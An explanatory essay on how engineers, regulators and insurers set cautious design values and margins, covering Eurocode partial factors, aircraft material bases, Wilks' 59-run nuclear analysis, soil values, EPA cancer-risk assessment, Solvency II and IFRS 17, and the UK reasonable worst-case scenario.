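BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural design* (2002), the British edition of the standard that governs the other Eurocodes, sets the characteristic value at the 5% quantile when low values are unfavourable. On a normal distribution, that quantile is 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so a gap of 8 MPa between the two implies a standard deviation of about 4.9 MPa. The divisor of 1.5 is called a partial factor because each uncertain quantity in the calculation has its own factor.

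The same standard tells engineers to use mean values for stiffness. The sag of a beam depends on the concrete along its whole length, where strong and weak patches average out, and too much sag is usually a nuisance rather than a danger. Using the formula in Eurocode 2, the standard for concrete, an engineer would calculate a stiffness of 33 GPa from a mean strength of 38 MPa. An engineer who entered 20 MPa instead would get 27 GPa, and would overestimate the sag of an uncracked beam by about a fifth. If the builder then curved the beam upwards to cancel the predicted sag, the floor would have a hump.

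In a few calculations, a high value is the unfavourable one. For example, when concrete shrinks between two rigid walls, stronger concrete pulls harder on the walls before it cracks, so the engineer needs an upper characteristic value for its strength.

The partial factor also changes with the situation. *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors for the Design of Steel-Reinforced Concrete* (Feiri, Lux and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second-generation Eurocode 2 keeps a factor of 1.5 for normal design but uses 1.15 for accidents such as explosions and 1.0 for deflection and cracking. Engineers therefore treat the 30 MPa concrete as 20 MPa under everyday loads and 26 MPa in an explosion. The factor for accidents can be lower because an explosion is unlikely to coincide with unusually weak concrete.

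Engineers adjust loads upward instead. The characteristic wind or snow load has a 2% chance of being exceeded in any year, while the characteristic weight of the structure itself is usually its mean. Engineers typically multiply permanent loads by 1.35 and variable ones by 1.5, so a column carrying 1,000 kilonewtons of permanent load and 500 of variable load has a design load of 2,100 kilonewtons. At a design strength of 20 MPa, the column must be about 32 centimetres square, ignoring its steel bars. With unfactored loads and the mean strength, 20 centimetres would be enough. The cautious values for loads and strength compound to make the area 2.7 times as large, but here the code writers can compare the combined result with a target.

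### From a failure target to a design strength

The target is a reliability index, written β. The strength of a structural member, *R*, and the effect of the loads on it, *E*, are assumed here to be independent and normally distributed. The member fails if *R* − *E* is negative, and β is the number of standard deviations by which the mean of *R* − *E* exceeds zero. The Eurocode target for ordinary buildings over 50 years is 3.8, which corresponds to a calculated failure probability of about 1 in 14,000. The target falls to 3.3 (1 in 2,000) for structures where little is at stake, such as barns, and rises to 4.3 (1 in 117,000) for structures such as grandstands.

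Köhler (2020), in *Calibration*, shows how to divide this single target between the two sides. With means μ and standard deviations σ, the requirement is

μ_R − μ_E ≥ β √(σ_R² + σ_E²).

The square root equals α_R σ_R + α_E σ_E, where each weight α is that side's standard deviation divided by the square root. Rearranging gives

μ_R − α_R β σ_R ≥ μ_E + α_E β σ_E.

The left side is the design strength and the right side is the design load effect. Each weight depends on both standard deviations, so an engineer couldn't calculate the design strength of concrete without knowing what it will carry. The Eurocodes avoid this problem by fixing the weights at 0.8 for strength and 0.7 for load in most cases. In Köhler's example, a rod whose capacity varies by 10% and whose load varies by 34%, the exact weights are 0.62 and 0.79, so the fixed weights would be slightly cautious.

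With an index of 3.8 and a weight of 0.8, the design strength lies 0.8 × 3.8 = 3.04 standard deviations below the mean. A normally distributed strength has a 0.12% chance (about 1 in 850) of falling below that level. The design load effect lies 2.66 standard deviations above its mean and has a 0.4% chance of being exceeded. The calculated chance of failure is much smaller than either, because a member weaker than its design value can still carry an ordinary load.

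### Why the table gives 20 MPa

For C30/37, 3.04 standard deviations below the mean is about 23 MPa. If the strength follows a lognormal distribution, which cannot go below zero and is the more usual assumption for materials, the corresponding value is about 26 MPa. The tabulated value is 20 MPa because the partial factor covers more than the variation between test cylinders. Concrete in a finished wall is compacted and cured less carefully than in a cylinder, the wall may be thinner than designed, and the formula for its resistance is only approximate.

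Feiri and colleagues set out the calculation in the new Eurocode 2. The partial factor is exp(0.8 × 3.8 × *V*)/μ, where *V* is the total scatter as a fraction of the mean and μ is the ratio of the mean resistance to the value the engineer enters. *V*² is the sum of the squares of the independent sources of scatter. In the code's figures for a related factor, for shear, cylinder strengths have a scatter of 10%, and concrete in place is assumed to be 5% weaker than the cylinders on average, with a further scatter of 12%. Suppose that dimensions and the resistance formula together contribute another 7%.

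| Uncertainty included | Total scatter | Partial factor | Design strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinders only | 10% | 1.15 | 26 MPa |
| Cylinders and concrete in place | 15.6% | 1.44 | 21 MPa |
| All of these, plus dimensions and formula | 17.1% | 1.50 | 20 MPa |

The design value is therefore best understood as a low quantile of the finished member's resistance. It would be a far more extreme quantile of cylinder strength alone, since only about 1 in 9,000 cylinders would break below 20 MPa if their strengths were normally distributed.

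The margin depends on listed uncertainties, so better control of them can reduce it. The Institution of Structural Engineers explains that designers may use a factor of 1.4 if the scatter of concrete strength is at most 10% and the dimensions meet tighter limits. This raises the design strength to 21.4 MPa. *The second generation Eurocodes* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists a new brittleness factor among the changes to the code. This factor lowers the design strength of grades above 40 MPa but does not affect C30/37. In Britain, BSI's *UK National annex to Eurocode 2* (2026) took effect on 31 March 2026, and the old and new codes coexist until 30 March 2028.

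Not all characteristic values follow the 5% rule. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) puts the characteristic strength of structural steel at about the 0.01% quantile. The partial factor for steel is 1.0, so almost all the caution is in the characteristic value. An engineer who assumed that 5% of steel beams were weaker than their characteristic strength would overestimate the share by a factor of about 500.

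### Aircraft materials: how sure of the quantile?

A strength quantile estimated from ten specimens is less certain than one estimated from a thousand. Aircraft engineers include this uncertainty in the definitions of their design values. At least 99% of the material should be stronger than the A-basis value, and at least 90% should be stronger than the B-basis value, both with 95% confidence. The confidence level refers to the method. If many laboratories each tested a fresh sample and calculated an A-basis value, about 95% of them would get a value that at least 99% of the material exceeds.

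Suppose the strength of an aluminium alloy is normally distributed, and tests give a mean of 500 MPa and a standard deviation of 15 MPa.

| Value | 10 specimens | 30 specimens | Unlimited specimens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical (mean) | 500 MPa | 500 MPa | 500 MPa |
| B-basis | 465 MPa | 473 MPa | 481 MPa |
| A-basis | 440 MPa | 454 MPa | 465 MPa |

More testing raises the A-basis value by up to 25 MPa without making the alloy stronger. A manufacturer can therefore compare the cost of extra tests with the cost of extra metal.

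US airworthiness rules base the choice of material value on what would happen if a part failed. The designer must use the 99% level if the failure would make a component lose its structural integrity, but can use the 90% level if other parts would safely take over the load. Typical values provide no such assurance, and engineers use them to predict how a structure will normally behave. The designer also multiplies the largest loads expected in service by 1.5, so the material value provides only part of the aircraft's margin.

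### Fifty-nine runs of a reactor model

Nuclear engineers simulate accidents because they can't melt down a real reactor to test it. In the standard case, a large pipe breaks, the cooling water escapes and the fuel heats up until emergency pumps refill the core. US rules limit the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 1,204°C (2,200°F).

From 1974, the rules for nuclear reactors prescribed conservative models. Operators had to assume, for instance, 20% more heat from radioactive decay than the standard curve of the time gave. More than a decade of experiments showed that these models overstated temperatures by a wide margin. This restricted how reactors could run without a matching gain in safety. Combining pessimistic assumptions can also lead a model to describe an accident that could not happen. The International Atomic Energy Agency has warned that such models may get the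 order and timing of events wrong, which matters to anyone who uses them to train operators.

In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to accept realistic models as an alternative, provided that operators quantified the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. Its guidance treated 95% as high enough. In practice this became the 95/95 rule, under which the reported temperature must be at least the 95th percentile of the model's results, with 95% confidence.

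A simple way to satisfy the rule is to run the model 59 times, drawing all the uncertain inputs at random each time, and report the highest temperature. Each run has a 95% chance of landing below the true 95th percentile, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. In the other 95.2% of cases, the highest temperature is above the 95th percentile. With 58 runs, the chance that all fall below it would be 5.1%, which is just too large. The argument, which goes back to the statistician Samuel Wilks in 1941, works for any continuous distribution and any number of uncertain inputs. Aircraft engineers can also use it to take the strength of the weakest of 29 specimens as a valid B-basis value, or the weakest of 299 as a valid A-basis value.

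Half the time, the highest of 59 runs is above the 98.8th percentile, so the result is usually more cautious than the rule requires. It also varies a good deal between sets of runs. Both facts give an operator a reason to run another set. An operator who ran two sets of 59 and reported the lower maximum would have a nearly 10% chance of giving a value below the 95th percentile, twice what the rule allows, and the report would look the same as one based on a single set. The analyst must therefore fix the number of runs in advance and count them all. The same applies to a developer who uses the method to test an AI system.

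The percentile also describes only the model's results. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* stresses that any such claim depends on the probability distributions assumed for the inputs, and calls biased distributions extremely dangerous. Running the model more times cannot reveal a mechanism that is missing from it. Analysts also keep some assumptions deliberately pessimistic, such as the failure of one safety system at the worst moment. Still, a regulator who receives a central temperature of 900°C, a 95/95 value of 1,080°C and the limit of 1,204°C can see how much of the gap between the central temperature and the limit is uncertainty and how much is spare margin, which the 1974 method could not show.

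### Soil: a cautious estimate or a prepared response

The ground is not made to a specification, and an engineer may have only a few boreholes to judge it by. The first version of Eurocode 7, the standard for foundations and earthworks, defined the characteristic value of a soil property as a cautious estimate of the value that governs failure. This definition allows engineers to use local experience, geology and judgement. When they used statistics instead, the chance that the governing value was worse than the characteristic value was to be no more than 5%.

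The characteristic strength of a soil is usually different from the 5% quantile of the test results. A slope slides along a surface many metres long, so its safety depends mainly on the average strength along that surface. Suppose nine tests of a clay give a mean of 60 kilopascals, with a known standard deviation of 15. The 5% quantile of individual results is about 35 kilopascals, but the engineer can be 95% confident that the mean is above about 52. The lower figure would suit a small footing that might sit entirely on a weak patch, while the higher one would suit a long slope in fairly uniform clay. Even with good statistics, the engineer needs judgement to decide which case applies.

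According to Moormann's *Second Generation of Eurocode 7*, the new code renames the old characteristic value a "representative value". It is still called "characteristic" if it comes from statistics, but "nominal" if an engineer selected it as a cautious estimate. JRC (2025) also lists a "best-estimate" value, for predicting how the ground will actually behave. A nominal value still has no exceedance probability, and two competent engineers may choose different ones, but readers can now tell from the name that it is a judgement.

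Ralph Peck, an American foundation engineer, described a different approach, the observational method, in a 1969 lecture. The engineer bases the design on the most probable conditions instead of cautious assumptions. Before work starts, the engineer also identifies the worst conditions compatible with the evidence, calculates what instruments should read in both cases, and prepares a response to every foreseeable bad reading. The builders then take measurements as they dig and change the design if necessary. At a deep excavation in Chicago, Peck's team sized the steel struts for the loads they thought likely, measured the load in every strut, and kept spares on site, of which they needed only a few.

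Eurocode 7 allows the observational method as one way to verify a design. Engineers using it still plan for a pessimistic case, but spend money on it only if it occurs. This works when problems develop slowly enough to measure and the design can still be changed. It is unsuitable for brittle failures, which give little warning. The method also depends on people carrying out the prepared response. In 2004 an excavation beside the Nicoll Highway in Singapore collapsed and killed four people. The official inquiry found that engineers had responded to excessive wall movements with new calculations that justified higher limits.

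### What the failure probability leaves out

Many structures fail because of human error, such as a designer omitting a load or a builder omitting bolts. The calculations behind the index of 3.8 do not include such errors. BSI's 2002 text calls the failure probabilities "notional" and states that actual failure rates depend significantly on human error, which partial factors do not cover. Formichi (2025), in *The Second Generation Eurocodes*, points out that the second generation takes the same position. Beck, Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues add that structures do not typically fail from a peak in a conventional load, which is the case the standard calculation describes.

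The calculated index also varies with the assumptions and the method of calculation. Köhler and colleagues applied the Eurocode rules to 810 design cases and found weighted average indices between 3.48 and 3.74, depending on which of three permitted ways of combining loads they used. All three averages are below the target of 3.8, whereas *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* reports averages that are generally above it. Both studies assess the same family of codes, so the averages evidently depend on the assumptions about loads and materials. In a numerical example in *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors for the Design of Steel-Reinforced Concrete*, the new code's simplified formula gives an index of 4.29 and a full simulation of the same member gives 3.57. The lower index implies a failure probability 20 times higher.

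One response is to treat the probability as describing what the engineer knows. In *Interpretation of probability in structural safety*, Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025) explain that engineers often call these probabilities nominal because they are conditional on a model and the available observations. On this reading, an index can rank two designs without predicting how many buildings will collapse. This is a fair defence of using the index to write codes, but it gives occupants no reason to believe their building is safe.

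The better reason is experience, because engineers had been building with safety factors for generations by 1970, before which codes had no formal reliability targets (Vrouwenvelder, 2023, *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice*). According to BSI, most Eurocode partial factors come mainly from calibration to this building tradition. Most buildings in that tradition stood despite ordinary mistakes, so the inherited factors probably absorb some human error, although the theory has no term for it. Köhler and colleagues add that nobody has reported higher failure rates in about 20 years of Eurocode use, whichever of the three load rules a country chose.

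Code writers have followed experience when it conflicted with the theory. Köhler and colleagues calculated which load factors would bring all their design cases closest to the target. The snow factor would rise from 1.5 to 2.35, the wind factor would rise from 1.5 to 1.94, and the factor for permanent loads would fall from 1.35 to 1.19. These changes would have roughly halved the spread of the reliability indices, which ran from 2.4 to 4.5 under one of the current rules. But Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues, in *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, advised caution about such a large change because the theoretical basis was open to question, the track record showed no urgent need and the economic consequences could be far-reaching. With the factors unchanged, some structures use more material than the target requires, while others fall short of the target.

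Since the partial factors don't officially cover gross errors, the codes address them in other ways. The 2002 standard recommends that a separate organisation check the design of the most consequential structures. The second generation explicitly requires robustness, meaning that unforeseen events should not cause disproportionate damage. *Fundamental Postulate in Structural Safety*, published in 1983, proposed describing safety with two numbers, the theoretical failure probability and a separate measure of proneness to gross error. The second number would be hard to estimate. Ren (2024) observes that investigations of structural failures mostly stop once they have found a "human error", without examining the conditions behind it.

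Experience helps least with a new material or an unfamiliar kind of structure, because neither has a track record. In such cases, the 2002 standard requires a conservative partial factor for the material unless suitable statistics show that the chosen value is reliable.

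## Rules that require the best estimate and the margin to be shown separately

Eurocode writers can check their combined partial factors against a reliability target. Health regulators have often multiplied several cautious inputs without such a check, producing results more extreme than anyone had chosen. US drinking-water law and the rules for insurers address this problem by requiring a central estimate as well as a margin.

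### How caution compounds

Suppose an assessor estimates the cancer risk from a polluted well by multiplying the 95th percentiles of three factors: the chemical's concentration, its potency and the amount of water people drink. The factors are independent and lognormal, and their natural logarithms have the same standard deviation, σ.

On a logarithmic scale, the three factors add instead of multiplying. Each input is 1.645σ above its median, so their sum is 3 × 1.645σ = 4.935σ above its median. But the standard deviation of the sum is √3 × σ, or 1.732σ, because independent errors partly cancel. The result is 4.935/1.732 = 2.85 standard deviations above the median, and the true risk has a 0.2% chance of being higher. σ cancels out, so this holds however uncertain the factors are.

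| Factors set at their 95th percentile | Standard deviations above the median | Chance that the true product is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 5% |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1% |
| 3 | 2.85 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 3.68 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 5.20 | 1 in 10 million |

If σ is 1, as it was for the flood, the assessor's figure is 139 times the median risk, while the true 95th percentile is 17 times the median and the mean is 4.5 times. To reach the 95th percentile of the product, the assessor should have entered roughly the 83rd percentile of each factor.

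The calculation depends on the three factors being independent. If they always rose and fell together, the product of their 95th percentiles would be the 95th percentile of the product, with no compounding. An assessor who doesn't know how the inputs are related therefore cannot attach a probability to the result. The same problem affects planning figures such as the 750,000 deaths in the UK's influenza plans, which came from multiplying a high infection rate by a high death rate.

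### What the drinking-water law requires

Congress amended the Safe Drinking Water Act in 1996 to make the EPA show more than a cautious figure. Under the U.S. Code's *National drinking water regulations*, the agency must publish a document in support of each regulation under this part of the Act. The document has to specify, "to the extent practicable":

- "each population addressed by any estimate of public health effects"
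- "the expected risk or central estimate of risk for the specific populations"
- "each appropriate upper-bound or lower-bound estimate of risk"
- each significant uncertainty, and studies that would help to resolve it
- the peer-reviewed studies that support or contradict the estimates, and how the agency reconciled them.

The law allows either an "expected" or a "central" risk, so the agency could report a mean or a median. For the well, one would be 4.5 times the other. The law also doesn't fix a percentile for the upper bound.

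The two kinds of estimate have different uses in the same law. The EPA first sets a health goal at a level with no known or anticipated harm and "an adequate margin of safety". It then sets the legal limit as close to the goal as is feasible. It must also publish a finding on whether the limit's benefits, including the health benefits likely to occur, justify its costs. If they don't, in most cases it may choose a weaker limit. An upper-bound risk estimate would exaggerate those benefits, while a central estimate alone would not show how large a safety margin the goal needs.

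### Upper-bound potency and reasonable maximum exposure

The EPA usually measures a chemical's potency by its cancer slope factor, the extra lifetime cancer risk per unit of daily dose. Scientists normally estimate it from animals or workers exposed to high doses and then assume that risk falls in proportion to dose. The agency has generally published an upper confidence limit on the slope rather than the best-fitting value.

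At contaminated waste sites, the EPA calculates a "reasonable maximum exposure", the highest exposure it can reasonably expect at the site, and often a "central tendency exposure" for a more typical person. The reasonable maximum combines high values for some inputs, such as years of residence, with average values for others, such as body weight, which limits how much the cautious assumptions compound. It is meant to fall between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles of risk.

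Suppose a well contains 0.01 milligrams of a chemical per litre. A high-exposure resident drinks 2.5 litres a day for 26 years, and a typical one drinks 1.2 litres a day for nine years. Both weigh 80 kilograms and drink from the well 350 days a year. The upper-bound slope is 0.1 per milligram per kilogram of body weight per day, and the central slope is half that. Averaging the dose over a 70-year life gives these risks:

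| Exposure | Upper-bound slope | Central slope |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable maximum | 11 in a million | 5.6 in a million |
| Central tendency | 1.8 in a million | 0.9 in a million |

Assessors usually combine the central exposure with the upper-bound slope, which gives 1.8 in a million here. A reader could easily mistake this for a central estimate of the risk, although it is twice the figure that uses central values throughout.

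### What applies in 2026

The president and the EPA cannot repeal the drinking-water requirement because it is part of a statute, but they have changed how the agency treats caution elsewhere. The executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025), issued by President Trump, requires federal employees to be open about how likely their assumptions are. It allows them to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires it or where such assumptions are otherwise pertinent to the agency's action. The order does not specify a percentile at which an assumption becomes overly precautionary.

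The main target at the EPA has been the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which has published toxicity values for the whole agency since 1985. In April 2026 David Fotouhi, the agency's deputy administrator, gave the job of estimating hazard and potency to the offices that write regulations for air, water, chemicals and waste. Those offices already did most of the exposure assessment, and he left that work with them. In *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, Fotouhi (2026) objected that stacked conservative assumptions could produce a "safe" level orders of magnitude below natural levels. The existing values remain public, but the EPA now warns on its *Integrated Risk Information System* website that they are not necessarily intended as regulatory levels.

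Fotouhi's main example was ethylene oxide, a gas that sterilises medical equipment and can cause cancer. Critics had pointed out that its IRIS value was at least 10,000 times lower than levels that occur naturally in the body. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), a proposal to withdraw limits on sterilisation plants, estimates that using another well-fitting model could have lowered the estimated potency up to twofold. Using the central estimate instead of the upper confidence limit could have lowered it up to threefold, and making both changes up to fivefold. These two choices therefore explain very little of the 10,000-fold gap. The gap does not prove an error either, because the IRIS value concerns the risk from exposure on top of what the body produces.

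The agency's main argument for withdrawing the limits was legal. It now reads the Clean Air Act as allowing only one review of the remaining risk for each industry. It gave the doubts about potency as an additional reason and asked for comments on them.

Opponents expect the April memo to weaken protection. Robert Sussman, a lawyer who has worked for the EPA, chemical companies and environmental groups, told ProPublica that anyone who wanted to ignore a regulation or permit could now cite the memo to dispute the IRIS number behind it. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental advocacy group, objects to a more basic change, reporting in *The Trump Administration's Pro-Cancer Agenda* (2026) that the EPA has moved away from the principle that carcinogens have no safe level, beginning with a reassessment of formaldehyde.

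Reporting the central and upper-bound estimates separately would have answered part of Fotouhi's complaint. IRIS could have listed both potencies for every chemical, as the agency eventually calculated for ethylene oxide, and each office could have used the one that suited its law. Moving the work to several offices doesn't ensure that any of them will publish both. It also makes it easier for offices to apply different amounts of caution, which makes their risk estimates harder to compare.

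### Does hidden caution distort priorities?

Economists argued against uneven caution long before the current dispute. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser complained that the EPA's policy makers usually saw only a "plausible upper bound" for cancer risks. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor doubles the expected value of each, the result is 32 times the expected risk. Policy makers might know that the figure is too high but not by how much.

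Regulators can rank risks wrongly when some estimates are exaggerated more than others. If every estimate were 32 times too high, the ranking would still be correct. But suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, and assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the chemicals are rival pesticides, a ban on B would push farmers towards A, the more dangerous one. Some of the EPA's rules produced such differences automatically. For example, because assessors used results from the most sensitive animals, a chemical tested on more species was likely to look more dangerous.

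The 1985 decision to cut lead in petrol had shown how this could matter. Opponents warned that the change could increase emissions of benzene, a carcinogen. The EPA had estimated the benzene risk from workers who breathed concentrations more than 1,000 times higher than those in ordinary air, and applied it to the whole population. For lead, it counted only effects that studies had documented near current exposures, and its figure for deaths from heart disease covered only white men aged 40 to 59. The lead rule went ahead despite this uneven comparison. It might prevent 5,000 deaths a year, against fewer than four cancers a year from benzene at petrol stations, and further analysis suggested that benzene emissions would probably fall anyway.

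Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted regulators to base decisions on the expected value, or mean. If a chemical has a 90% chance of causing cancer in 1 person per 100,000 and a 10% chance of causing it in 10 per 100,000, its expected risk is 1.9 per 100,000. That is about a fifth of the cautious figure of 10 but nearly twice the most likely figure of 1.

They also rejected the argument that risk aversion justifies using the upper bound. Someone who must choose between a certain cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 and a 5% chance of a risk of 1 in 1,000 should prefer the second, because the overall risk is only 1 in 20,000. Choosing by the upper bound would double the chance of cancer. If society dreads cancer more than other causes of death, regulators can give more weight to preventing it without inflating the estimate.

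This is a strong argument for showing the expected risk, but a weaker one for showing only that. Nichols and Zeckhauser themselves wanted assessors to report a range of estimates with probabilities. They admitted that for some crucial steps, such as extrapolating from animals to humans, nobody could judge the probabilities objectively, so experts would have to supply subjective ones.

### Are the cautious figures really cautious?

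In *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, the risk analyst Adam Finkel doubted that the estimates were as exaggerated as the critics believed. He accepted that uneven caution could distort comparisons, but argued that assessors commonly ignored indirect exposures, such as breathing chemicals that evaporate from a hot shower, and treated all people as equally susceptible. Some of the apparent excess caution might only be making up for these omissions.

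The available checks gave Finkel some support. For about two dozen substances, researchers could compare the risks predicted from animal data with cancers in people. One group found that the cautious methods agreed fairly well with the human data on average, which is evidence that they did not greatly exaggerate risks overall. But methods that are about right on average can still overestimate the risk from some chemicals and underestimate it from others, which would put the chemicals in the wrong order.

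A figure can also be less cautious than people believe. The EPA lowered its potency estimate for methylene chloride, a solvent, by a factor of nine because it considered the old value too conservative. An uncertainty analysis by government scientists indicated that the 95th percentile was 1.5 times the old value. By that analysis, the 95th percentile was 13.5 times the new estimate, which a reader who knew only that the EPA used upper bounds could not have guessed.

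Finkel replied to the compounding argument that risks often have long upper tails, which pull the mean far above the median. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about a fifth of homes exceeded that level. Similarly, the risk from the well has a 19% chance of exceeding its mean. This is a good reason not to regulate on the median, but it doesn't justify using the product of three 95th percentiles, which is still 31 times the mean.

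Differences in susceptibility between people are the most important omission in Finkel's case. Slides published by EPA (2015) quote the National Research Council's 1994 advice that the agency adopt a default assumption about these differences, instead of the implicit factor of 1, which treats everyone as identical. In 2009 the Council recommended raising estimates of population risk about sevenfold, assuming that a person at the 95th percentile of susceptibility is about 25 times as sensitive as the median person. For a lognormal distribution, this implies a σ of ln 25/1.645, or 1.96, and a mean of exp(1.96²/2), or 6.8 times the median. If the EPA's figures describe the median person, they must be raised by about that factor to describe the average.

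Bogen (2014) disputed this premise, arguing that the EPA's estimates had always described the average person in each exposure group. Finkel (2014), in *EPA Underestimates, Oversimplifies, Miscommunicates, and Mismanages Cancer Risks by Ignoring Human Susceptibility*, replied that estimates from both animal and human studies probably describe the median. Bogen seems to have the better argument for large, representative human studies, because the number of cancers divided by the number of people is an average however much the people differ. But many human studies follow small groups of fairly healthy workers, and studies of nearly identical rats can't show how much people vary. The sevenfold correction is harder to dismiss for estimates from those studies.

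Even if Bogen is right about the average, the most sensitive people face risks far above it. Finkel puts the gap between the middle of the distribution and either tail at 25-fold to 50-fold. A programme at the University of California, San Francisco, takes a similar view of effects other than cancer, and recommended that the EPA raise its adjustment for human variability to at least 42, with a further factor of ten for early life (UCSF PRHE, 2025). Fotouhi and these researchers want to move the same figures in opposite directions. Readers cannot tell from a single published number whether the two sides disagree about the average risk, the spread between people or how much protection the most sensitive should have.

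### An insurer's balance sheet

Solvency II, the EU's supervisory regime for insurers since 2016, similarly requires them to value unpaid claims as a best estimate plus a separate risk margin. The best estimate is the mean of future payments, discounted for the time until payment. The risk margin is the extra amount another insurer would want for taking over the obligations. A third figure, the solvency capital requirement, is a one-year value-at-risk at the 99.5% level.

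Suppose an insurer expects accident claims to cost £100 million. It needs £20 million of capital this year, £10 million next year and £5 million in the third year, after which it will have paid the claims. The original Solvency II rules set the annual cost of holding such capital at 6%. Ignoring discounting, the risk margin is 0.06 × (20 + 10 + 5), or £2.1 million. The UK has used a rate of 4% since the end of 2023, which would reduce the margin to £1.4 million. The EU rate is due to fall to 4.75% in January 2027. Neither reform changes the £100 million best estimate, so readers can see that the smaller margins do not reflect lower expected claims.

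IFRS 17, an international accounting standard that took effect in 2023, also starts from the mean. It adds a risk adjustment, which is the compensation the insurer itself requires for bearing uncertainty about insurance payments. The insurer can choose how to calculate this adjustment. Suppose the final cost of claims is normally distributed with a standard deviation of £10 million, and the insurer sets its total liability at the 75th percentile. The risk adjustment is then 0.674 × £10 million, or £6.7 million.

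| £ million | Solvency II | IFRS 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 130.0 | 130.0 |
| Best estimate of claims (mean) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Separate margin | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Left for shareholders | 27.9 | 23.3 |
| Required capital (one-year 99.5% value-at-risk) | 20.0 | Not part of the standard |

Under Solvency II, the insurer has £7.9 million more than the required capital. If its actuaries had quietly raised the "best estimate" to £110 million, it would appear to be at least £2.1 million short. When the claims then cost £100 million as expected, the extra £10 million would appear as profit, and investors might credit the managers with an unusually good year.

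### Comparing confidence levels

Because companies choose their own methods, IFRS 17 requires each one to disclose the confidence level of its risk adjustment. A company that sets the adjustment another way, such as by the cost of capital, must work out the equivalent confidence level. The £2.1 million margin in the example would correspond to about 58%. Insurers have disclosed percentages ranging roughly from the sixties to the nineties, but a company with a higher percentage isn't always more cautious.

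The time horizon is one reason. The example's 75% refers to the final cost of the claims. Some insurers instead consider how much their estimate could change in one year, which is less uncertain. If £20 million is the 99.5% loss over a year, the one-year standard deviation is £7.8 million, and the same £6.7 million adjustment corresponds to 81%.

Compounding margins also affects the confidence level that a group discloses. Suppose a group owns four such insurers with independent claims, and each sets its liability at the 75th percentile. Their adjustments add up to £27 million, but the standard deviation of the group's total claims is only £20 million. The group could describe the same £27 million as a 75% level for each company or a 91% level for the whole group.

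The margin needed for a given confidence level also depends on the shape of the distribution. The flood in the first section had a 69% chance of costing less than its mean, so an insurer of that flood could report a 69% confidence level while holding no margin above the best estimate. For the accident claims, whose distribution is symmetric, the same level would require an adjustment of about £5 million. An analyst comparing the two companies would need the adjustment in pounds, the horizon and the level of aggregation as well as the percentage.

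## The UK reasonable worst-case scenario: definition and record before COVID-19

For each major risk, a UK government department describes a reasonable worst-case scenario (RWCS), which emergency planners use to decide what the country should be able to cope with. The government defines this in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) as the worst plausible version of a risk, "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". An insurer that adds a margin to its best estimate must disclose a confidence level, but an RWCS has no confidence level and often no best estimate beside it. The *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a classified assessment, covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. Officials assess slower problems, such as climate change and the effects of AI, by another method.

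### How a department writes and scores a scenario

UK government guidance for an earlier edition of the classified assessment told departments to write a "challenging yet plausible" version of each risk, based on evidence such as historical precedents or intelligence reports. Departments could consult scientists, industry and the intelligence agencies. The Cabinet Office, which ran the assessment, could challenge their scenarios. Every risk needed such a scenario so that officials would not compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another.

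The department then estimates the harm the scenario would do, including deaths, economic costs and the loss of services such as water and power. The Cabinet Office converts these estimates into an impact score from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). The department also places the likelihood of the scenario in one of five bands, looking five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, because these threats change faster.

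| Likelihood score | Stated chance | Equivalent five-year chance for a malicious risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | More than 25% | More than 51% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 12–51% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 2.5–12% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 1 | Less than 0.2% | Less than 0.5% |

The last column assumes that the chance of an attack stays the same from year to year. On that assumption, a cyberattack and a flood can have the same likelihood score even though the cyberattack is more than twice as likely over any period.

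In the 2026 pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill from an unknown pathogen, though the true share could be higher or lower, according to the guide. The scenario scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, the same as the loss of drinking water. Officials put its chance at between 5% and 25% over five years, but they do not say how likely a pandemic, once started, is to turn out worse than the scenario.

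Departments choose the severity of a scenario by judgement, and the likelihood score depends on that choice. Suppose the town in the first section has a 20% chance of a flood in the next five years. If the department chooses a flood that costs at least £10 million as the scenario, the likelihood is 10% and the score is 4. If it instead chooses the £80 million embankment failure, the chance of a bill at least that large is 0.4% and the score is 2. In 2011 the government said that planning for the reasonable worst case gave planners "a high probability" of meeting the demands of an emergency, but it did not give a figure.

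Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist who advised the government during the 2009 influenza pandemic, told a parliamentary committee that the reasonable worst case was "a subjective term". In evidence quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate* (2011), he recalled that two chief scientific advisers had challenged the influenza scenario by pointing out that bird flu killed 60% of people known to have caught it.

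Judgement may be good enough for a rough ranking. SPI-M (2011), the government's committee of pandemic modellers, said the scenario's role in the register was to give an order of magnitude for influenza compared with other risks. An error of a factor of two hardly matters for that purpose, but it matters much more to someone deciding how many mortuary places to prepare.

### The American version has a probability

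US forecasters use the same phrase for a figure with a stated chance of being exceeded. When a hurricane threatens the Atlantic or Gulf coast, the National Hurricane Center publishes a map of how deep the seawater could be at each place. The *Potential Storm Surge Flooding Map* (2016) shows what the center calls a reasonable worst case, a depth with about a 1-in-10 chance of being exceeded at any location.

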